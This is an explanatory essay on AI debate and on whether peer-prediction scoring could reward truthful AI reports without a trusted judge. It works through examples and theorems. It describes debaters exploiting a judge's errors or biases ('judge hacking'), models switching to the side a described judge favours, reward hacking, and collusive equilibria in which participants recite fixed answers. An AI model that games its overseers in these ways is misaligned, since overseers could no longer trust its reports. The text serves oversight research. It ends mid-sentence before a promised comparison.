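# Can AI debate reward truthfulness without a trusted judge?

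## What the judge does in AI debate, and what replacing it would mean

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer truthfully when their trainers cannot check the answers themselves. Two AI debaters argue about a question before a judge, usually a person, whose verdict decides which debater receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. In the more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person rates a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more frequent. That works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good.

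Debate helps a human judge tell which debater is being truthful, but the judge still decides, and if the verdict is wrong, training rewards the wrong debater. Peer prediction, a body of theory from economics and computer science, doesn't use a verdict. It scores each participant only by comparing its reports with those of the others. Whether such scores could replace the judge depends on what the judge contributes.

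### The game of 2018

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, using an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

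Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Neither of them lists everything about either place. The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments and counterarguments too large for anyone to read, but a debate between strong opponents follows only the branch on which they most disagree.

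The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can expect to do better by changing only its own strategy.

Complexity theory gives this hope some support. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one adviser can show it evidence x, the question becomes whether there is some x for which H(q, x) accepts, and the judge reaches the larger class NP. With two opposed debaters, the question becomes whether there is a first statement such that for every reply there is a further statement, and so on,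 for which H accepts. With polynomially many rounds and optimal play, this covers PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. However, the theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, and H never errs at its one small step. A human judge has no such guarantee, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

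They also considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which would make the game less like a contest in deception. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on consistent lies. The zero-sum reward removes that shared interest, but any scheme that rewards participants for matching one another restores it.

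### Honesty, competence and resistance to exploitation

A designer who relies on the judge makes three separate assumptions. The first is that the judge is honest, meaning that it votes as the instructions ask and not for a favourite. The second is that it is competent, meaning that it can follow the arguments and weigh them. The third is that the debaters can't exploit its errors. This is a stronger assumption than competence, because a judge who is right about nearly all ordinary debates may still be wrong about the unusual ones that a clever debater steers towards.

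Irving and colleagues raised most of the doubts about the judge's competence themselves. People tend to accept an argument whose conclusion they already believe. A judge might have to check a single inference on page 1,729 of a proof without knowing what its terms mean. A judge may also need to weigh evidence from several sources together, while a debate narrows to one point. Tests with people soon supported these worries. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which one person defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem (for instance, whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts) and another defended a worse answer. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated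 judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from the weak part of the case.

Newer results show some benefit from debate but fall well short of that target. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve.

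The one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran on machines showed an early sign of exploitation. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. But while the judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The liar took advantage of how easily a 5 could be passed off as an 8.

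Researchers now call this failure judge hacking. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a small number of errors in judgement can lead to a large error in what the system learns. Debate may still leave less room for judge hacking than the alternatives do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task) under debate and under ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements on four oversight games in which debate did best of the protocols tested, although success under every protocol declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

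### Why an honest vote is not enough

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that honesty, in the everyday sense, is the wrong thing to ask for, even though it looks like the easiest of the three to secure. In his example, the judge can add no more than two numbers, while the debaters can add a list of any length.

A dishonest debater claims that the list 3, 14, 9, 22, 7, 11, 16, 9 sums to 92, when it sums to 91. Debate is supposed to expose the error by repeatedly halving the list. The debater must give a sum for each half, and says 48 and 44. The opponent disputes the 44. The debater splits that into 18 and 26, the opponent disputes the 26, and the judge can then check the claim that 16 plus 9 is 26. With a list of 1,024 numbers, the opponent would make nine such choices and the judge would check one addition.

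The judge could instead vote for whichever total seems likelier after the exchange. It has verified only one of the four pairs, so it knows that one debater made one false statement, but it can't independently tell whether the total is 91, 92 or something else. If it distrusts both debaters, the unverified partial sums leave it about where it began. It might instead trust the debater who answers first, because in a well-trained system that debater can take the true answer and leave the second with a falsehood. The judge then discounts the second debater's objections as probable lies, and even a proven error may look like an innocent mistake. Either way, a debater gains nothing by splitting the sum, since every partial sum it states is one more thing to attack. The problem is worse early in training, when nobody's partial sums are credible yet and a debater that begins to argue well gets no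 reward for it.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied with a different rule for the judge, which depends on how many rounds are left. With none left, the judge gives its best guess. With N+1 left and no statement challenged, it gives the answer that would be right if each debater could have defended each statement in a debate of length N. Applied to the list, a judge with no rounds left adds a pair of numbers. A judge with one round left accepts unchallenged sums of pairs, since the opponent could have exposed a false one by narrowing the debate to that pair. The same reasoning extends to longer debates. If a statement is challenged, the debate moves to that statement. Christiano referred to rules described by Barnes and colleagues, under which the outcome of that narrower debate decides the whole game, whatever the judge thinks of the original question.

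This repairs the incentive. The liar loses because 16 plus 9 is 25, whatever the judge thinks about the total. But Christiano granted that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training, when debaters do not yet know how to challenge, and that it holds only in a weaker form even at the end. He described how much a judge may infer from a claim surviving a debate of a given length as an open research question. Barnes and colleagues had already met a case where the inference fails. A dishonest debater presents a very large argument with a small flaw, and the opponent knows the flaw exists but cannot find it. Under the rules, the judge must then treat the argument as correct. After reading those rules, Demski said they answered some but not all of his confusions.

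So debate needs a judge who applies a rule, and the rule is sound only if the debaters are already good at catching each other. Later protocols with proofs of honesty still depend on the judge because, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), they specify how the human judge should evaluate the arguments.

### How judges shape what debaters defend

A debater whose goal is to win has reason to study the judge as well as the question. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for this behavior. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, asked each model each question five times, and took its most frequent answer as its prior belief. They dropped every question on which rewording changed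 any model's stance, which left 145. They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

The models often abandoned their prior belief to argue the judge's side. They rarely did so when given the same choice without a description of the judge, and the difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy, a format with one adviser and no opponent (p < 0.0001). The experiment involved no training, so the result covers only how the models behave when asked to persuade. The judge described to them was also partly fictional, because the model that delivered the verdicts, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective. It still picked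 the same side of a question in roughly 78 to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of who was arguing, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its own prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. In debate's favour, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

Biased judges can still be useful, however. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. They rated factual claims about the disease as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds. In another 448, a single copy acted as a consultant and argued for one side, which was right about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy,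 so debate finished 10 points ahead. The gap was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 points among sceptics, where it could be chance (p = 0.2). The final version of the study adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10% across the two topics.

### Measuring what the truth is worth to a debater

Accuracy describes where the judge ends up. What training responds to is the difference between the pay for arguing the truth and the pay for arguing a falsehood, and Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, define a measure of it, the agent score difference:

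ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one instead. These probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 in one run and the false answer 0.6 in the other, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

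Judge accuracy can be misleading. If a judge believed whatever the agent chose to say, it would be very accurate on easy problems, because present models mostly choose the right answer there. But both probabilities would equal one, so the ASD would be zero and a liar would earn exactly as much as a truthful agent.

The COVID-19 sessions can be read in the same way. When the consultancy rows that Rahman and colleagues report are added up, the judge chose the consultant's answer in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 63% where it argued for a falsehood. In debate, the truthful side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%. Arguing for the truth succeeds less often in debate than in consultancy, but its advantage over arguing for a falsehood roughly doubles, from 21 percentage points to 40.

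Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared consultancy and debate on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the agents. For the averages, they replaced the logarithm with the Brier score, a squared-error score, which reduces the ASD to twice the gap between the two probabilities. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and debate between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge who heard no argument scored 1.24. Most of the incentive in that debate therefore came from what the judge could work out alone, and that part disappears on questions too hard for the judge. The experiment also relied on models that lie when told to, and on problems with known answers, which are needed to calculate an ASD.

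### Paying for a report

A designer who replaces the judge's verdict needs another basis for payment. In the theory of such payments, a participant receives a signal, which is its private information about a question, such as the result of its own attempt to check a proof. It then makes a report, either an answer or a probability, to the mechanism, which is the set of rules that turns reports into payments. The designer sees only the report, which may not reflect the signal.

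Where the truth will eventually come out, a proper scoring rule is enough. This is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is what the forecaster really believes. The logarithmic score pays log r if the statement proves true and log(1 − r) if it proves false, where r is the reported probability. Consider a debater that believes a statement with probability 0.7:

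| Report | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

Exaggerating to 0.9 gains a little when the statement is true and loses a lot when it is false. In general, a forecaster with belief p who reports r expects a payment of p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). This is largest at r = p, the only point where its derivative with respect to r is zero. Some other plausible payments reward exaggeration. If the payment were r for a true statement and 1 − r for a false one, the same debater would expect 0.3 + 0.4r and would do best by reporting 1.

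A proper scoring rule still needs an outcome to score the forecast against. If that outcome is the judge's verdict, the debater does best by forecasting the verdict. For example, if a debater believes a statement with probability 0.7 but expects the judge to uphold it with probability 0.9, its expected logarithmic score is −0.325 for reporting 0.9 and −0.441 for reporting 0.7. The rule therefore rewards the debater for honestly predicting the judge's decision, including any errors it expects the judge to make.

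Peer-prediction mechanisms score each participant using other participants' reports. A participant's best report then depends on what the others will say, so the guarantees concern equilibria. A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that a participant who expects the rest to be truthful cannot gain by lying. The definition allows other equilibria too, including some in which no participant's report depends on its signal.

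Many of these guarantees also assume a common prior, which is a single probability distribution over everyone's signals that all participants share before seeing their own. Suppose two models check a proof, and both believe that 80% of such proofs are sound and that each checker finds 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones to be sound, with independent errors. Before looking, each gives a 76% chance that the other will find the proof sound. That chance rises to 86% for a checker that finds the proof sound and falls to 43% for one that finds a flaw. What one checker finds is therefore evidence about what the other will report, and a mechanism can use this link to score reports even when nobody knows whether the proof is sound.

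A debater assigned a fixed side argues for it whatever its signal, so its stated position carries no information about what it knows, and no reward can make that position truthful. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested to Demski that debates use yes-or-no questions with preassigned sides. He agreed that this would greatly reduce his worries about the honest judge, but said that it would no longer make sense to speak of a truth-telling equilibrium. Rahman and colleagues assigned sides in this way, as most experimenters do, whereas debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers.

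Judge-free scoring can therefore apply to an answer a debater chooses freely, a probability the debater assigns to a claim, and the report of a separate model that checks someone else's answer. It does not score the speeches for and against, though a checker may read them before it reports.

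## Theorems: scoring reports against other reports

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a proof is sound but can't check it. Sound and flawed proofs are equally common. Two participants examine the proof separately, and each reaches the right answer 80% of the time ("yes" for sound, "no" for flawed). Their errors are independent given the truth. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time:

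| | Second finds "yes" | Second finds "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First finds "yes" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| First finds "no" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

A truthful participant reports its own finding, even though one finding in five is wrong. Before looking at the proof, a participant puts the chance that the other will find it sound at 50%. After finding the proof sound, it raises that estimate to 68%. The mechanisms below all base payments on that shift, without checking whether the proof is actually sound.

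### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the first of these mechanisms in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). A participant reports only "yes" or "no". The mechanism converts this report into the forecast that a participant who gave it truthfully would make about its peer's report, then applies the logarithmic score to that forecast. Payments here are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so a 50% forecast scores −1 whichever report the peer makes.

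A report of "yes" becomes a forecast of 0.68 that the peer also reports "yes". The participant receives log₂ 0.68 = −0.556 if the two reports match and log₂ 0.32 = −1.644 if they don't. If the peer is truthful, the participant's expected payment is:

Truth: 0.68 × (−0.556) + 0.32 × (−1.644) ≈ −0.90

Lie: 0.32 × (−0.556) + 0.68 × (−1.644) ≈ −1.30

The designer can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing the incentive.

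Paying for agreement would also work in this example, because a participant's peer has probably found the same thing it did. But it fails for a participant that expects to be in the minority. Suppose 90% of proofs are sound, with the checkers as accurate as before. A participant that finds a flaw still thinks the proof is probably sound (69%), and gives a 62% chance that its peer will report "yes". If it were paid for agreeing, it would report "yes" too. Under the rule of Miller and colleagues, "yes" now counts as a 78% forecast that the peer will report "yes", and "no" counts as a 62% forecast. This participant believes the second forecast, so it expects a score of −0.96 from telling the truth and −1.07 from lying.

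The designer has to know the common prior to make these conversions, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) notes. A designer who wrongly assumed even odds would convert "yes" to 68% and "no" to 32%. The participant that found a flaw would then expect to score −0.97 by lying and −1.23 by telling the truth, so the mechanism would reward the lie. The reports on that one proof would not reveal the mistake. A designer is unlikely to have reliable figures of this kind for a new AI system on a new type of question.

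### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec removed this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) by asking the participants for the missing information. Each participant gives an answer and also forecasts what share of the group will give each answer. Write x̄ₖ for the share that chose answer k, ȳₖ for the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, and yₖ for one participant's own forecast. That participant receives two scores:

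Information score for answering k: log₂(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

Prediction score: the sum over all answers j of x̄ⱼ log₂(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the designer chooses. The prediction score uses a proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with the actual shares, and it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The information score is positive for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

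In a large group, each participant has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether a proof is sound, and the prior odds are even. If the proof is sound, 80% answer "yes". These participants forecast a 68% share for "yes", while the other 20% forecast 32%, so the geometric mean is about 58%. The information score for "yes" is log₂(0.80/0.58), or about +0.45. For "no", the actual share is 20% and the mean forecast is 37%, which gives about −0.90. If the proof is flawed, the two scores swap. A participant that found the proof sound is 80% confident in its finding, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.90 = +0.18 for answering "yes" and −0.63 for answering "no".

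The serum also works where simple agreement failed. When 90% of proofs are sound, a participant that finds a flaw expects a score of +0.18 for reporting it and −0.45 for reporting "yes". The designer doesn't need to know that rate, because the forecasts already reflect it.

Truth wins for a reason that Bayes' rule makes visible. In a very large group, the share x̄ₖ equals the probability that a participant finds k given the true state of the proof. Compare it with the forecast of a single peer whose signal is s. Because errors are independent given the truth,

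log P(k | truth) − log P(k | s) = log P(truth | k, s) − log P(truth | s).

The last term doesn't depend on the participant's answer. The term before it is the logarithmic score of a forecast about the truth, made by someone who knows the peer's signal s and assumes the participant's signal is k. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the participant does best to report its true signal. In effect, the shares of a large group replace a revealed truth.

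In a small group they can't do this, partly because each participant's answer changes the shares that determine its own score. Consider a group of three from the example with even odds, where the other two are truthful. A participant that finds the proof sound has an expected information score of 0.35 for answering "yes" and 0.40 for answering "no", because answering "no" makes "no" more common than the others forecast. With α = 1 and an honest forecast of 68%, its total expected score is 0 if it answers truthfully and 0.02 if it lies. Prelec's theorem avoids the problem by assuming infinitely many participants.

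Witkowski and Parkes found a version for yes-or-no questions that works with groups of three or more, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2012). The participants again give an answer and a forecast, but the mechanism uses a quadratic score. If y is the forecast probability of "yes", the score gives 2y − y² when the outcome is "yes" and 1 − y² when it is "no". For someone who believes "yes" has probability p, the expected score is highest at y = p and falls by the squared distance between y and p.

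To score the first participant's answer, the mechanism takes the second participant's forecast and raises it if the first answered "yes" or lowers it by the same amount if the first answered "no". The amount is the distance from the forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For example, a forecast of 0.68 is 0.32 from 1, so it shifts to either 1.00 or 0.36. The mechanism then scores the shifted forecast against the third participant's answer.

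Suppose the first two participants both found the proof sound. There is then a 76% chance that the third did too, and a forecast of 1.00 is closer to that than 0.36 is. If the first found a flaw instead, the two findings cancel and the chance is 50%, which is closer to 0.36. The two cases in which the second participant found a flaw are symmetric. The first participant doesn't know which case it is in, but a truthful report moves the forecast in the better direction in all four. A second quadratic score rewards the first participant's own forecast. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) lists later versions that handle more than two answers.

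### Source, target and expert

A further design gives the forecasting to a separate participant. It comes from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023) by Schoenebeck and Yu. One participant is the source, another the target and a third the expert. The expert first states a probability for the target's report without any help, then states a new one after reading the source's report. The source receives

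log₂ P(target | source) − log₂ P(target),

which measures how much its report helped the expert. In the form that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, the expert receives the sum of the logarithmic scores of its two forecasts, so it does best by stating what it believes. If it received the difference, as the source does, it could gain by making a deliberately poor first forecast.

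In the example with even odds, the expert begins at 50% and moves to 68% for whichever answer the source gives. The source receives log₂(0.68/0.5) = +0.444 when the target's report matches and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.644 when it doesn't. A truthful source expects

0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 ≈ 0.096 bits.

A source that always lies to a trusting expert expects −0.296.

The figure of 0.096 is the mutual information between the two findings, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. To see why, weight each possible payment by its probability:

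Σ P(s, t) log₂ [P(t | s) / P(t)] = Σ P(s, t) log₂ [P(s, t) / (P(s) P(t))] = I(S; T).

The sum runs over all pairs of source report s and target report t, and the last expression is the definition of mutual information. It also equals the target's initial uncertainty, 1 bit, minus the 0.904 bits that remain once the expert knows the source's report. That 0.904 is a truthful participant's expected loss under Miller and colleagues' rule. The formula has no term for whether the proof is sound. Payment for a finding depends on how well it predicts other findings, and the example connects findings to the truth only by assuming that they are 80% accurate and otherwise independent.

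In this example, a source earns less if it distorts its report. If it reverses a random quarter of its answers, it matches the target 59% of the time (0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.59). An expert that doesn't know about the reversals still forecasts 68%, and the source's expected payment falls to slightly below zero (−0.002 bits). If the expert does know, it forecasts 59%, and the source's expected payment is the mutual information between the distorted report and the target, 0.024 bits.

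No distortion can do better than the truth, even when the expert understands it perfectly. Let S be the source's signal, R the report it makes from S, perhaps with some randomness, and T the target's report. The information that S and R together carry about T can be split in two ways:

I(S; T) + I(R; T | S) = I(R; T) + I(S; T | R).

The second term on the left is zero because R contains nothing about T beyond what S already contains. The second term on the right can't be negative. Therefore I(R; T) ≤ I(S; T), which is known as the data processing inequality. In the example, the truthful source earns 0.096 bits and the distorted report earns 0.024, because the random reversals destroy the other 0.072. The only distortions that lose nothing are those the expert can undo, such as always swapping "yes" and "no" when the expert knows about the swap.

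### The theorem for language models

Qiu and colleagues use this design to score language models. In their version, n participant models answer a question, and m expert models, which may be much smaller, supply the probabilities. P(target | source) is the probability that an expert assigns to the text of the target's answer after reading the source's answer. The participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's score is its average reward as a source. A participant earns nothing as a target, but it has no reason to give a worse answer in that role because it gives the same answer in every role.

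In their Theorem 1, which they describe as a classical result from Schoenebeck and Yu, each participant has a personal answer (its signal) and may report that answer or some transformation of it. All participants and experts share a prior over everyone's personal answers, which the designer needn't know. If each participant's and expert's payoff is its average score, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium among participants with private information) for every participant to report its personal answer and every expert to report its true probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff, calculated before anyone sees a signal.

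If training brings the models to this equilibrium, the theorem implies that they will report what they have found, without any model or person having to recognise a correct answer. The expert doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, but the theorem assumes that it knows exactly how each participant's answer bears on the others'. A real language model has only the probabilities it has learned. Under the theorem, another equilibrium may also earn exactly the same reward as the truthful one, and Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't consider collusion. Their Theorem 2 replaces the shared prior with a large and varied pool of participants and experts, but gives a weaker, approximate guarantee.

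The published algorithm's loops include rounds in which the same model is both source and target, and the argument works only if these rounds are left out. Once the expert has read the source's answer, it can predict that answer with certainty, so the reward in these rounds would be −log P(answer), which is highest for the answer the expert least expected beforehand.

This kind of score can also rank models, but it needs more than two participants. In the theorem's own setting, the expected payment is the same in both directions because I(S; T) = I(T; S), although Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help an expert predict a less informed target but not the other way round. Two truthful participants therefore earn equal amounts even if one is far more accurate. A third participant breaks the tie. If three participants are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent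 errors and even odds, their total expected payments as sources for the other two are about 0.25, 0.22 and 0.12 bits.

### Many questions at once

The mechanisms so far work on a single question and need either a designer who knows the prior or participants who supply forecasts. When the same participants answer many similar questions, the designer can learn how their reports are related from the answers alone. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes the general approach of giving each participant a reward equal to the mutual information between its reports and a peer's.

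The difficulty is that no payment rule based on a fixed number of questions has an expected value exactly equal to the mutual information, because of the logarithm in its formula. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced it with the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For a two-by-two table, this is the product of the two entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. In the example with even odds:

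| First participant's strategy | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09 |
| Reverses a random quarter of its answers | 0.295 × 0.295 − 0.205 × 0.205 = 0.045 |
| Always answers "yes" | 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

Distortion lowers the determinant because determinants multiply. A reporting strategy is itself a table, giving the probability of each report after each signal. Applying the strategy multiplies the original table by this one, so the new determinant is the product of the two tables' determinants. The strategy that reverses a quarter of its answers has determinant 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5, so 0.09 becomes 0.045. No strategy has a determinant larger than 1 in absolute value, and only truthful reporting and relabellings reach 1.

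The designer sees the reports but not the underlying probabilities, so the mechanism has to estimate the determinant from the reports. It divides the questions into two groups, makes a table for each group of how often the participants gave each pair of answers, and pays the product of the two tables' determinants. Multiplying two independent estimates gives a payment that depends on the square of the true determinant, so participants whose findings tend to be opposite also earn a positive amount. In Kong's illustration with 11 questions, the determinants are −6 and −4 and the payment is 24.

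With four yes-or-no questions, two in each group, the expected payment is four times the squared determinant. It is 0.0324 for two truthful participants, 0.0081 if one of them reverses a quarter of its answers, and 0 if one gives constant answers. The actual payment can only be 1, 0 or −1. When both participants are truthful, it is 0 about 92% of the time, and its standard deviation is nearly nine times its mean. The guarantee applies only to the average payment, so a designer would need many batches of questions to distinguish the incentive from noise.

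Kong proves that the mechanism is dominantly truthful, which is a stronger property than truth being an equilibrium. First, truthful reporting gives a participant the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. For example, if the peer reverses a quarter of its answers, the determinant is 0.045 when the participant is truthful and 0.0225 when it also reverses a quarter. Second, if the participant believes that at least one peer with related findings is truthful, truthful reporting has a strictly higher expected payment than any strategy other than a relabelling. This second condition rules out a flat fee, which would satisfy the first. The mechanism needs only two participants, and they don't need a common prior.

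The mechanism needs at least two questions in each group when the answers are "yes" and "no", because a single question fills only one cell of the counting table, which makes the determinant zero. For questions with C possible answers, it needs at least 2C in total, so it needs at least ten five-option questions.

A cleverer payment rule can't reduce this number. In *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, Kong (2026) considers rules that pay zero on average when reports are unrelated and under which distortion never raises the expected payment, whatever the true probabilities are. The probability of any sequence of reports on d questions is a product of d entries from the table, so the expected payment is a polynomial of degree at most d. Kong proves that when both participants choose among C answers, every such polynomial is divisible by the squared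 determinant, which has degree 2C.

The same proof shows that the method's weaknesses are unavoidable under these conditions. For example, if a model grades on a five-point scale and its only peer answers yes or no, the model's expected payment is always zero. With three or more possible answers, the determinant can also be zero for findings that are related, for instance when one row of the table is the average of the other two. Kong offers a different four-question rule for any number of answers, which protects against relabelling and against reports that ignore the signal. It doesn't always protect against merging answers. In a three-answer example, a participant that merges two of its answers into one raises its expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

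### Alike questions and constant strategies

The determinant mechanism assumes that the participants' findings follow the same joint probability distribution on every question and are independent across questions. It also assumes that each participant applies one reporting rule to all the questions. Giving each participant the questions in a separate random order is meant to make the second assumption reasonable.

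Both assumptions fail if participants can see a difference between the questions. Suppose that half the proofs come from a textbook, where 90% are sound, and half come from student work, where 10% are. Half of all the proofs are still sound, and two truthful checkers still have a determinant of 0.09. But a participant that answers "yes" for the textbook and "no" for the student work, without reading any proofs, has a determinant of 0.12 with a truthful peer. The mechanism rewards this participant more than one that checks the proofs, although the designer learns from it only where each proof came from.

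A participant may also read the whole batch before answering any of it. For example, a reviewer who has rejected three papers in a row may hesitate to reject a fourth. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines such strategies for the determinant mechanism. As long as every peer applies the same rule to every task, truthful reporting remains a best response, even among strategies that consider all the signals together. Truthful reporting is therefore still an equilibrium.

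Telling the truth is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy whatever the others do. In Frongillo's counterexample, a peer answers four questions "yes, no, yes, no" regardless of what it finds. A truthful participant scores zero on average, while one that recites the same pattern scores 1 every time. If both recite it, both score more than they would by telling the truth.

Frongillo also cites an earlier result that the determinant mechanism is in general not truthful when signals vary continuously and participants have to convert them into a few possible answers. This bears on AI systems because a model that has checked a proof is likely to have a degree of confidence rather than a plain "yes" or "no".

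### What no multi-question mechanism can do

The determinant mechanism can't distinguish a truthful participant from one who systematically swaps "yes" and "no". Zheng and colleagues prove that any mechanism without outside knowledge has this problem, so none can be strictly truthful, meaning that a participant loses by any departure from the truth when the others are truthful. Suppose a designer thinks two situations are possible. In one, a participant's truthful "yes" goes with the peer's "yes" 80% of the time. In the other, the participant's truthful "no" goes with the peer's "yes" 80% of the time. Truthful reports in the first situation look exactly like swapped reports in the second, and vice versa, so a mechanism that punished swapping in one would punish honesty in the other. This holds for any number of questions and any payment rule, provided each participant uses the same strategy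 on every question.

The designer can avoid this problem if it knows only that one participant's finding makes the same finding by a peer more likely. It can then use a rule introduced by Dasgupta and Ghosh in *Crowdsourced judgement elicitation with endogenous proficiency* (2013). In one version, a participant earns 1 if its report matches the peer's report on the same question, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different question. When half of proofs are sound, a truthful participant's expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. When 90% are sound, a participant that finds a flaw and reports "no" matches the peer's report on the same proof with probability 0.38, but on a different proof with probability only 0.26. Its expected score is therefore 0.12 for truthfully reporting "no" and −0.12 for reporting "yes". The comparison with a different question corrects for how common each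 answer is, which the designer had to know in advance under Miller and colleagues' rule.

Zheng and colleagues also describe exactly when such rules exist, among mechanisms that score a participant's report on each question separately. A participant's belief that its peer will report "yes" is a probability between 0 and 1. For any overall frequency of "yes" among the peers, there must be a cut-off that separates every belief a participant might hold after finding "yes" from every belief it might hold after finding "no". In Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the cut-off is the overall frequency. The mechanism must also be able to estimate the cut-off without bias from the peers' reports on the other questions. With more than two possible answers, beliefs lie in a higher-dimensional space, and flat boundaries replace the cut-off. If the beliefs can't be separated in this way, the designer needs to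 know more or ask participants for something else.

One alternative is to ask for a probability that the proof is sound. Kong and Schoenebeck designed a payment for this in 2018, for participants whose errors are independent given the truth and a designer who knows the prior odds. With two participants and even odds, if they report probabilities p and q, each receives

log₂ [ pq / 0.5 + (1 − p)(1 − q) / 0.5 ].

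Two reports of 0.8 earn log₂ 1.36 = 0.444 bits, while reports of 0.8 and 0.2 earn −0.644. These are the same payments the source received earlier, so a truthful participant again expects 0.096 bits, but one that exaggerates 0.8 to 1 expects only 0.038. Zheng and colleagues show that, within its setting, this mechanism works for every problem where any mechanism could.

They also find that the designer has little choice over what to ask. Suppose two participants make independent errors, and the designer is unsure how accurate they are. If the designer scores each question separately and asks for averages over a participant's beliefs, it can draw out truthful answers only when those averages reveal the participant's complete set of probabilities. For instance, a designer could not reward a checker for truthfully stating the expected number of errors in a proof if the number might be 0, 1 or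 2. It would have to ask for the probability of each.

The main mechanisms compare as follows:

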